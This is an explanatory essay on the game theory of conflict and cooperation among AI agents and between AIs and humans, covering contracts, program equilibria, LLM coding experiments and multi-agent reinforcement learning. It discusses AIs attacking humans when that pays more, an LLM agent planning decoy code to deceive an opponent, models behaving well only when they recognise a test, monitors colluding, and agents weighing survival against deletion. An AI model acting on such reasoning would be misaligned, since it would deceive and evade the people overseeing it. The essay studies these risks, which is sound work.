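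In the model, giving AIs a legal right not to be shut down keeps the peace only while people exploit them. People keep such an AI working mostly for them, which gives them a payoff of 3,500 and the AI 1,500. The AI obeys because attacking would give it only 1,000. If people became more generous and left it alone, it could gain 5,000 by attacking.

The arrangement is also fragile. If a one-sided attack brought the attacker 3,999 instead of 5,000, people and AIs would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, but no version of this right would keep the peace. The AI needs at least 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to ignoring it, which adds up to more than 3,999. People would also have little reason to keep a promise that costs them money. And if they expected AIs to become stronger, they would have the reason Fearon describes to attack early, so the AIs could not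 rely on the promise.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce contracts for ordinary trade, such as one in which people provide computing power in return for a vaccine design. In the model, each exchange brings each side 3 points. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than 5,000 points, the most it could have gained by attacking.

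This is again a repeated game, but with a much larger future at stake. Salib and Goldstein recognise that a known last exchange would undo the result. They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges required. This is true only if the discount factor is high enough. Endless trade at 3 points an exchange is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one exchange to the next. This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, the total never exceeds 3,000. Frequent trade would make the condition easier to meet, because at a thousand exchanges a day, 0.9994 per exchange is equivalent to only about 0.55 per day. But an AI that expects its owner to replace it soon has little reason to wait for the profits.

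Trade also does not solve the problem of pre-emption. Even when peaceful trade is worth more than 5,000 to each side, a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. Mutual attack is therefore still an equilibrium, and the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. If trade is worth 6,000, a side does better by attacking if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is above 50%. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold rises to 83%. More trade makes peace less sensitive to suspicion as long as the prize from attacking stays at 5,000, but trade that enriches both sides would probably also increase what an attacker could seize.

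Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review of cross-country studies found that about twice as many linked trade with peace as found the opposite. These findings make the mechanism credible, but they come from groups that needed one another's work.

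The main objection is that the same may not be true of AIs. As AIs improve, human labour may lose its value, leaving people with nothing to trade. Salib and Goldstein reply that, by the principle of comparative advantage, even an AI that does everything better than people may gain by hiring them for lesser tasks, because this frees its time for more valuable work. The principle is sound, but it implies only that both sides gain something from trade. In their model, peace requires the AIs to gain more from trade than from taking everything by force, which comparative advantage doesn't guarantee. Salib and Goldstein accept that the most powerful systems might need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them.

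The same doubt affects people well before such systems exist. Contracts would let AIs acquire computing power, which could shift the balance of power toward them, as the upgrade does on the server. Salib and Goldstein argue that people would still have no reason to strike early, because trade benefits both sides. That holds only if people expect AIs to keep trading once the AIs are stronger. If people expect AIs to stop needing them, people are in the position of Fearon's declining power, and a good deal today won't make it safe to wait.

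## Can software agents bind themselves in ways people cannot?

An agent whose rival is about to grow stronger may attack early because the rival can't credibly promise to stay moderate. People deal with such problems partly through courts and, according to Frank's theory, partly through emotions that others can recognise. A software agent may also be able to check another agent's code instead of trusting its promises.

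### Programs that read each other

Suppose each server agent's operator submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then makes tonight's move. If neither operator could do better by submitting a different program, the pair is a program equilibrium, a term Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

The simplest cooperative example, which Conitzer and Oesterheld trace to the 1980s, is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Two copies get 3 points each. If one operator submits a different program, the remaining copy defects, and the operator who submitted the different program gets at most 1 point. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable in a single round, without reputation or guilt.

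This approach is fragile because it requires an exact copy. Two programs that behave identically but use different variable names would defect on each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) relaxes the requirement so that programs can cooperate with others that are merely similar.

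A program could also run the other program to see what it does. But if both try this, each waits for the other's answer and neither finishes. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests counting a program that never finishes as defecting, in which case both would get a payoff of 1.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues avoid the endless loop with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. As long as its rules of proof can't prove a false statement, no program can exploit it.

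It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955:

1. Suppose there is a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. Each FairBot can then prove that the other cooperates, so each cooperates.
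3. Anyone who reads the two programs can therefore prove the statement "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove a statement of this form can also prove "both cooperate" on its own, without the "if".
5. Both FairBots find that proof and cooperate.

A similar argument can't show that two FairBots will defect, because a FairBot doesn't act on proofs of defection. FairBots also cooperate with each other when they are written in different programming languages. A practical version can only check proofs up to some length, but it still cooperates with a copy of itself if that limit is high enough.

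FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although defecting would earn it 2 more points. Another program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits unconditional cooperators. So an agent can cooperate reliably with partners that would punish defection and still exploit those that would not.

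Small differences in design can reverse the outcome. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) compared a limited version of FairBot, which defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, with a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. When the two meet, the second program cooperates and FairBot defects. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns either program into the other, so they must make opposite moves, and since FairBot can't be exploited, it must be the one that defects. By the same symmetry, two copies of the second program both defect if they can search through long enough proofs, even though its rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's.

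### Cooperation by simulation

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a much simpler program. It cooperates outright with a small probability. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

If the probability is 0.1, for example, two such programs each have a 10% chance of cooperating without simulating the other. Otherwise, each simulates the other and copies its move. The simulated program follows the same rule, so the chain of simulations ends after ten levels on average. The program at the end cooperates and each one above it copies that move, so both programs always cooperate and get 3 each.

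Now suppose one operator submits a program that always defects. Oesterheld's program cooperates with it 10% of the time and otherwise copies its defection, so the defector averages

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4

This is less than half of what it would get by submitting Oesterheld's program. The probability of unconditional cooperation has to be fairly small, though. At 0.6, the defector would average 3.4 and the equilibrium would no longer hold. A program that defects only some of the time is harder to deter, so with these payoffs the probability can't exceed one-third.

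*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that a program that chooses its move by simulating its opponent is easy to implement and works against opponents whose code is hard to interpret. It only has to run the other program, not prove anything about it. With three players, however, the number of simulations can grow without end. If each program simulates both of the others 90% of the time, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average.

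### Is the code on display the code that runs?

All of these programs depend on each agent running the program it shows. If the second server agent displays a FairBot and then runs something else, the first agent's proof is about the wrong program. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other side observes, the only stable outcomes in which players don't randomise are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

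Some systems come close to meeting the requirement. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) gives the example of smart contracts, programs on a blockchain such as Ethereum that can inspect one another. A language model is a much harder case because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules. It could write a short, readable program and give that program control of the processor lock. The other agent would then need to know that the model can't take back control, which depends more on the server and its operator than on the model.

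Simulation might help with agents whose inner workings nobody can read. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a game in which one player can give another $10, which triples to $30, and the receiver decides how much to return. Ordinarily the receiver has no reason to return anything. But if the giver may first run a simulation of the receiver, the receiver can't be sure whether it is the real one or the copy, and returning a good share may persuade the giver to hand over real money. This works only if the receiver can't tell the difference. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about testing in general, since an agent that recognises a test can behave well in it and differently elsewhere. Current language models sometimes recognise tests, so their good behaviour in a simulation is weak evidence of how they will behave outside it.

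Full transparency isn't always desirable either. In simulated populations studied by Duclaux and colleagues, programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other. The researchers treat this as a warning, because developers may use one AI system to check another, and the two could cooperate by covering up for each other.

### Extortion and the race to commit first

Letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* notes that program equilibria can produce every "individually rational" outcome, meaning one in which each player gets at least what it could secure against hostile opponents. In the server game, that minimum is 1 point.

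Some of these outcomes are extortionate. Suppose the first operator submits a program that locks the second agent out 60% of the time and shares otherwise, provided the second agent always shares with it. If the second agent refuses, the program always locks it out. The second agent averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points by agreeing and gets at most 1 by refusing, so it agrees, and the first agent averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2. If the second agent's program always shares with that exact program and locks out any other, neither operator can gain by switching programs.

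Either operator could make such a demand. Suppose each operator chooses between a demanding program and an accommodating one. The accommodating program shares equally if it can and otherwise accepts the worse deal.

| | Second accommodates | Second demands |
|---|---|---|
| **First accommodates** | 3, 3 | 1.2, 4.2 |
| **First demands** | 4.2, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

An agent does best to demand if the other will accommodate, and to accommodate if the other has already bound itself to demand. Each therefore has an incentive to bind itself first, where the other can see it, which creates a commitment race. If both bind themselves before reading the other's program, each gets a payoff of 1 and neither can back down, whereas two angry house sellers could calm down later.

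Another drawback of haste is that an agent commits before it has learned much about the other side. It might instead bind itself to refuse any unfair deal. It loses only 0.2 points here by refusing, and the other agent no longer has a reason to demand such a deal. But this commitment, too, works only if the other side sees it in time, so it doesn't end the race to commit first.

If both operators had to submit their programs at the same moment, neither could go first, but each would still have to guess which equilibrium the other has in mind. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that if each player picks an equilibrium slightly better for itself, the resulting combination may not be an equilibrium, or even a good outcome. Step-by-step disarmament is safer than one large commitment, but it doesn't always lead to cooperation, and working out in advance whether it can is computationally hard.

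### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, people wrote the programs in this research. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could read and write them. The researchers first gave models 239 existing strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Even at 88% accuracy, an agent that relied on such readings would still misjudge about one program in eight, and real opponents might write code to mislead it.

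In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair went through ten stages. At each stage, both agents studied the other's previous program and wrote a new one, and the two programs then played for ten rounds. The programs could also read each other's current code as they ran. The researchers gave the agents one of three objectives:

- Payoff-maximising agents were to get the highest score they could.
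- Cooperative agents were to do the same as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, while defending themselves if necessary.
- Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent wherever this helped, including through the way they wrote their code.

One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as on the server. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

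GPT-4o classified what the programs did. Cooperative agents mostly wrote countermeasures against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents most often tried to exploit a weakness and were the only ones to use feints often. Payoff-maximising agents mixed attack and defence. In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent worked out how to predict its opponent's next move and planned to hide this behind a decoy function and misleading comments. The finished program made the prediction but contained neither the decoy nor the comments, so the disguise mostly failed. The plan still shows why an agent that can read another's code may not understand it.

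Deceptive agents did not score especially well. Every type of agent did best against cooperative partners, and deceptive agents exploited them only moderately. To see which types would spread, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which types with above-average scores grew and the others shrank. Payoff-maximising agents took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix. Transparency allowed cooperation to survive but did not drive out deception.

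These results are weaker evidence about program equilibrium than the set-up suggests. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat, which needs only the record of past moves. Cooperation may therefore have come mainly from playing ten rounds in a row. A single-round version would better test whether language models can use code as a commitment.

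In a smaller experiment that came closer to the theory, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, with no coordination between the two authors. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. But the instructions also suggested falling back on tit for tat when it was unclear whether the programs were similar, so it's hard to know how much comparing programs contributed to the cooperation.

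### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Agents that can't read each other can still bind themselves through an outside arrangement. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four kinds:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see a record of what the new partner did before. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
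- **Mediation.** Players can let a third party choose their move. Everyone knows its rule in advance, for example "cooperate for both if both delegate, and defect if only one does".
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Mediation resembles the program that cooperates only with copies, except that the agents check a single public rule instead of each other's code. Contracts can do more because they change the payoffs. Suppose the server agents agree that any agent that locks out a sharing rival must pay that rival 3 points. If the rival shares, an agent now gets 2 points for locking it out and 3 for sharing. If the rival defects, the agent gets 1 point for defecting too and 3 for sharing. Sharing is therefore best whatever the rival does. A guilt penalty leaves mutual defection stable, but the payment also compensates the victim, so mutual defection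 is no longer an equilibrium once both agents have signed.

The experiment used four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, which works like the game of undercutting on quality. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. For mediation and contracts, the models proposed the terms and voted on them.

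Without any arrangement, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The table shows the models' payoffs on a scale where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulated population shifted towards the higher-scoring models.

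| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not measured |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | Not measured |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Contracts worked best in the mixed population. Mediation caught up once selection had removed weaker models, some of which had often failed to delegate. Repetition did almost as well after selection, and it needs no outside enforcer. Reputation did badly, although its fuller version can in theory support cooperation as well as the other mechanisms. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, which suggests they didn't use the information sensibly.

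Selection made cooperation more common under these arrangements and rarer without them. This partly answers the worry that models cooperate only because they haven't worked out how to exploit each other. The models that earned the most points for themselves were the ones that sustained cooperation, and their written reasoning mostly appealed to self-interest. But each combination of models ran only three times, so the overall averages are more reliable than the result for any one pairing.

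A high total can also be split unevenly. Under contracts in the mixed population, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% on this scale, more than universal cooperation would have given it, while Claude averaged 56%, with a wide margin of error. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in these games. As with programs, universal defection is still an equilibrium under every arrangement, since players can refuse to sign or delegate.

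The researchers' software enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's rule. *CoopEval* therefore tests whether models will use a reliable commitment device, not whether they could build one or would respect one they could break.

### What replaces emotion, and what survival adds

Guilt and anger make an agent credible by changing what it will do and letting others see the change. A verified program does both more precisely than an emotional expression can, because it can specify exactly which partners the agent will cooperate with and what would make it retaliate. Agents that can't read each other's programs can use a contract with a deposit instead, and in either case emotion would add no further credibility.

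A software agent's commitment is only as credible as the verification or enforcement behind it. For today's language models, that credibility has to come mostly from an operator, a mediator or a payment system that the model can't override. Commitment is hardest when an agent could become strong enough to seize or rewrite the device that enforces it. For instance, if an agent that is gaining power has promised to stay moderate, an upgrade that replaces its program would also delete that promise.

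Whether an agent that wants to survive will accept such limits depends on how they change its chance of being eliminated. In the first-strike example from the previous section, being attacked first left an agent with 0.43 if it had no fear of death and 0.15 if it did, compared with 0.90 from lasting peace. Suppose each agent could give up the ability to strike first, but there is some chance that its rival's commitment is fake and the rival will attack.

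If the alternative to the deal is a scramble in which each agent is equally likely to strike first, the scramble is worth 0.75 to an agent without fear of death, and that agent should accept the deal if the chance of a fake is below about 32%. For an agent that fears death, the scramble is worth only 0.55, and the agent should accept if the chance is below about 47%. Fear makes it more willing to bind itself because the scramble is so dangerous. But if the rival probably wouldn't have attacked anyway, giving up a means of defence can raise the risk of elimination, and fear becomes a reason to refuse.

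An agent that wants to survive can also pledge its own existence. It could let a mediator delete it if it breaks an agreement, which would deter it more strongly the more it valued its future. An agent that doesn't care whether it continues would have to pledge something else, such as computing time or the success of its project. But a mediator that can delete an agent for cheating can also delete it by mistake, or threaten to do so for other reasons, so an agent that values survival would want strong evidence that it can trust the mediator before giving it that power.

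## What do agents trained by reward learn when resources are scarce?

Contracts and readable programs help agents that can predict what a partner will do. An agent that learns from scratch by reinforcement learning may not make such predictions. It learns by trial and error, so it has to come across cooperation or conflict by chance before it can learn either.

### How separate learners end up defecting

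Suppose the two server agents know nothing about the prisoner's dilemma. Each keeps an estimate of the payoff from sharing and from locking out. After each night, it moves the estimate for the move it made a little towards the payoff it got. For example, if an agent valued locking out at 2, locked the other out and received 5, moving a tenth of the way would make the new estimate 2.3. Each agent usually picks the move with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other.

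At first both agents choose at random. Against a rival that shares half the time, sharing earns 1.5 points on average and locking the rival out earns 3, so both agents start locking out more often. If the rival shares with probability p, sharing earns an average of 3p and locking out earns 1 + 4p, so locking out is better by 1 + p for any p. Both agents therefore end up locking each other out almost every night and earning about 1 point each, down from an average of 2.25 when they chose at random.

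Neither agent can escape this alone, because sharing with a defector earns 0, which lowers the agent's estimate of what sharing is worth. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) calls such learners "independent". Each treats the other as part of its environment, so it can't tell a partner that has become hostile from a server that has become slow. An agent with a memory could learn that locking its partner out tonight gets it locked out tomorrow, but only if the partner already retaliates and forgives.

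### Gathering and Wolfpack

An agent can defect in a single move in some games, but in most conflicts it also has to learn how to attack or how to work with a partner. Leibo and colleagues studied this in "sequential social dilemmas", games in which cooperation and defection are ways of behaving over many steps. To test whether a game qualified, they matched agents that had learned peaceful or aggressive behaviour against each other and put the average scores in a two-by-two table. The game qualified if those scores fit the payoff pattern of a social dilemma.

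In the game Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each, which reappear after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. A hit doesn't change anyone's score, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. This is a small version of an incentive to dominate, although the rival comes back and the game doesn't involve self-preservation.

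After 40 million training steps, agents fired at each other more often when apples were slow to reappear and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents didn't learn to attack, because one agent couldn't collect all the apples. Most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

In Wolfpack, two agents chase a single prey. If one catches it while the other is nearby, both get a reward, and it is larger than the reward for a lone catch. Defecting means hunting alone. Agents hunted together more when the bonus for a joint catch was larger or when the partner could be further away and still share in the reward.

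The researchers then changed the agents and kept the rules the same.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | More aggression | More joint hunting |
| More patience (a higher discount factor) | More aggression | Less joint hunting |
| Larger store of past experience | Less aggression | More joint hunting |

Agents with larger networks attack more in Gathering and cooperate more in Wolfpack because a larger network makes the harder behaviour in each game easier to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while mostly ignoring its rival, but hitting a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy and coordinating with a partner is hard. Whether more capability pushes agents towards dominance or cooperation therefore depends on which takes more skill under the game's rules.

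The comparison covers only two network sizes, and the standard network had two layers of 32 units, which is tiny by current standards. A much more capable agent might learn both behaviours easily, and then the payoffs alone would determine whether it attacked.

Patience increased aggression in Gathering, probably because firing takes time now but brings extra apples later. In the models of conflict discussed earlier, a longer future similarly made it more attractive to eliminate a rival. In Gathering, patience had this effect even though the rival returned.

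### A shared supply that can run out

Apples in Gathering always grow back. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) instead makes regrowth depend on how many apples the agents leave. At each step, an empty spot with more than four apples nearby has a 10% chance of growing a new one. With one or two nearby the chance is 1%, and with none it is zero, so if agents take every apple in an area, none grow there again until the game restarts.

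A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Groups of independent learners went through three phases:

1. For about 900 games, the agents wandered around and gradually got better at finding apples. They learned not to use their beam, which removed a rival for 25 steps, because it brought them no benefit. Apples stayed plentiful.
2. The agents then became so good at harvesting that they destroyed the supply about halfway through each game. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
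3. After about 1,500 games, they discovered that removing a rival left more apples for themselves. Attacks spread, and the total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

The second phase resembles what happens on the server, where both agents also end up with less than half of what they got from random play. The recovery in the third phase is more surprising, and it happened because attacks kept some agents out of the game at any given time, so fewer were harvesting and the apples could grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

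The fighting was still inefficient. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to use it. But the average harvest was highest when seven agents didn't use it. Each hit removed an agent for only 25 steps. If the removal had been permanent, the same mechanism would have protected the apples by reducing the population.

Exclusion also produced inequality. When only one of twelve agents had a beam, it guarded a small territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others, which generally stripped the rest of the map. When all twelve had beams, outcomes were more unequal on maps where walled regions had a single entrance. On one such map, where some regions were richer than others, the agent that first learned to keep rivals out stayed ahead for the rest of training, even though all the agents had identical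 abilities.

### Guilt and envy as part of the reward

Developers can also change what the agents are trying to maximise. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from behavioural economics that penalises unequal results. If agent i receives rᵢ in a group of N agents, it learns from

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

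where each sum covers all the other agents j. The α term grows as others get further ahead and works roughly like envy. The β term grows as the agent itself gets further ahead and works roughly like guilt.

On the server, an agent that locks out a sharing rival is 5 points ahead, so it gets 5 − 5β. If it shares too, it gets 3, which is better when β is above 0.4. This is equivalent to a guilt penalty g above 2. Envy has the opposite effect, because an agent that shares with a defector gets −5α instead of 0 and so has even less reason to risk sharing.

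Envy becomes useful when agents can punish each other. Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five, in which an agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. They got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05. With that α and four rivals, each point by which one rival is ahead lowers an envious agent's reward by 1.25 points, so it can easily be worth giving up a point to fine that rival. Even the small β can matter, because the agents compared running totals of recent rewards and were penalized at every step while the gap lasted.

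The guilt and envy terms worked in different games. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In groups of five agents with the guilt term, two did most of the cleaning, and the group earned a lot. Cleaning relieves guilt quickly because it produces apples for others to eat. Envy didn't help, since a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

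In Harvest, a version of the game with regrowing apples, guilt helped only a little. Envy helped much more. A single envious agent out of five kept the harvest sustainable by fining agents that took too much, but the group lost a large share of its earnings to the fines.

Timing mattered in both cases. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. It is hard for an agent to connect eating an apple now with a shortage hundreds of steps later, and an immediate penalty means it doesn't have to. Frank argued that guilt plays much the same role in people.

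Both penalties have drawbacks for a designer. Guilt works only if most agents in the population have it, because the others can exploit the guilty ones. This also happened to agents with non-social guilt in the simulated populations described earlier. Envy gives an agent a reason to hurt anyone who is doing better. In a simpler two-player test, envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer neighbour's apples, even though they gained none themselves. An agent trained to feel envy might protect a shared resource in one setting but sabotage a successful rival in another.

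### Sharing a team's reward

A more direct approach is to pay each agent partly for the group's result. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Two teams of five characters, called heroes, fight to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the weight on the team's result "team spirit", τ. If a hero earns ρᵢ itself and the team average is ρ̄, the hero learns from

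rᵢ = (1 − τ) × ρᵢ + τ × ρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero learns only from its own result, and at τ = 1 all five learn from the same number.

For the server, when one agent locks out a rival that shares, the formula gives the defector 5 − 2.5τ points and the sharer 2.5τ. Locking out a sharing rival is no longer worthwhile once τ is above 0.8. But once τ is above 0.4, an agent does better to share even if its rival locks it out. Between those values, one agent does best to lock the other out, and the other does best to keep sharing. A modest team reward can therefore produce a stable but unequal arrangement, and equal cooperation needs a larger team reward.

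Team reward also changes how much an agent loses by dying. A hero that dies returns after a delay, but its death carries a penalty of 1 point before rewards are shared. At τ = 0.3, the penalty it learns from is 0.7 + 0.3/5 = 0.76. At τ = 1, the hero and each teammate lose 0.2, so a hero loses as much from a teammate's death as from its own. This gives it a much stronger reason to sacrifice itself when that helps the team.

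OpenAI set team spirit (τ) to 0.3 at first and raised it during training. Sharing all rewards from the beginning makes learning harder, because a hero is rewarded whenever a teammate does something useful and can't easily tell which of its own actions mattered. In a comparison of early training, heroes with no team spirit improved fastest at first, but those with τ at 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. Berner and colleagues expected full team spirit to be best later on but didn't test this. Hughes and colleagues mention a related "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent that shares in the group's reward learns to do little itself.

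The success of OpenAI Five is limited evidence about how independent agents come to cooperate, because copies of one network controlled all five heroes and the project aimed for them to win as a team. The heroes also cooperated only within their team. Training subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's own, so a hero gained from anything that hurt the other team. A team reward can remove conflict within a group while giving every member a stronger reason to attack outsiders.

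### Agents that must keep their energy up

None of these agents has anything like hunger. In "homeostatic" reinforcement learning, which *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews, an agent has an internal state such as an energy level, and its reward comes from moving that state towards a healthy value. If D is the distance from that value, usually called the drive, the reward at each step is

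r = k × (drive before the step − drive after it)

where k is a constant. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used such agents to test whether noticing another's need is enough to make an agent help.

The simplest experiment imitates research on monkeys that pass food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to a Partner that can't do anything for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step unless the agent eats. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row, the game ends for both.

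The researchers compared four versions, with 20 runs each:

| What affects the Possessor | Did it learn to help? |
|---|---|
| Only its own energy | No |
| Its own energy, and it can see the Partner's | No |
| Its own drive plus half of the Partner's | Yes, but it passed food indiscriminately |
| Both of these additions | Yes, and more often when the Partner was low |

Seeing the Partner's need made no difference on its own. Helping appeared only when that need also affected the Possessor's own drive.

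Under the formula used in this experiment, the drive is about 0.05 at high energy and 3 at low energy. A Possessor with high energy that passes food runs a 10% risk of becoming low, an expected loss of about 0.29. Without the coupling, it gets nothing in return. With the coupling, feeding a low Partner reduces the Possessor's own drive by about 1.47, half the difference between the low and high levels. This is more than the expected loss, so passing is worthwhile.

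The uncoupled agent didn't keep the Partner alive, even though the game ended for both if the Partner failed. The reward formula probably explains why. The agent loses reward when its energy falls and gets the same amount back when it eats, so the gains and losses largely cancel, and living longer adds little to the total. An agent can therefore have needs without much incentive to survive. A designer who wanted that incentive would have to add it, for instance as a penalty for dying.

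The result also held in two settings where agents could move. In one, either agent could have an accident and then depend on the other for food. Uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help, even though helping might have worked as mutual insurance.

In a final experiment, the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy from an outward "expression". It learned how its own expressions related to its energy and used this to interpret the Partner's. In the version where the Possessor moved along a row of squares to fetch food, pairs lasted about 350 steps when it could only observe the Partner's need. They lasted about 2,150 steps when the inferred need affected its own drive, and between 2,600 and 2,800 when it also received information about the Partner's state as an input. All the agents showed their energy in the same way and couldn't fake it, so the experiment avoids a problem that Frank's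 theory has to solve, which is how to recognise honest partners.

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) reported the same pattern, but it is a forerunner of this work, not independent confirmation. Yoshida and Man show that information about another's need doesn't give a selfish agent a reason to help. They don't show that empathy is necessary for helping, since a contract, a team reward or a partner able to retaliate could also provide a reason.

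### Which older findings have held up

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) supports the link between aggression and how effectively an agent can remove a rival. Its simulation is quite different from Gathering: agents search for food and can kill one another. At full strength, one attack was fatal. When the researchers halved the damage, agents attacked less often, each attack killed fewer of them on average, and the population grew. Halving the damage again had little further effect. Similarly, agents in Gathering fire more when a hit removes the rival for longer. This suggests that making agents harder to eliminate can reduce violence without changing their goals.

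A shortage may not hurt every agent equally. *The Energy Society* (2026) studied agents that take on jobs to earn energy, and halved the number of jobs from 12 to 6 a round. The researchers expected the agents to struggle, but two of the five took on more of the hard jobs and completed them more successfully, possibly because a shorter list made good opportunities easier to find. This doesn't contradict Gathering, because the experiment measured how well agents coped, not how often they attacked.

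Identical learners can still settle into unequal roles. *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) trained two agents to avoid colliding with each other. Although they started from symmetrical positions, they didn't learn to share the burden of getting out of the way equally. This fits the lasting inequality that Perolat and colleagues found among equally able agents. Researchers still test agents in commons games like theirs. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026), for example, puts two agents on a small grid with 16 apples.

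The idea that selfish learners will drift into mutual defection needs the most revision. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a mixed pool of partners, some still learning and others following simple fixed strategies. Two different learning methods both led to cooperation. The researchers trace this to three steps:

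1. An agent that meets many kinds of partner learns to identify the one it is facing and to adjust to it within a single match.
2. That makes it open to extortion. Another agent can learn to steer its adjustments and take a larger share of the reward.
3. When two extorting agents play each other, each one's pressure pushes the other towards cooperation, and both end up cooperating.

The agents needed varied training partners, because agents that trained only against one another had no reason to learn to identify their opponents. The older independent learners mostly trained that way, so some of their defection may have come from narrow experience rather than selfishness.

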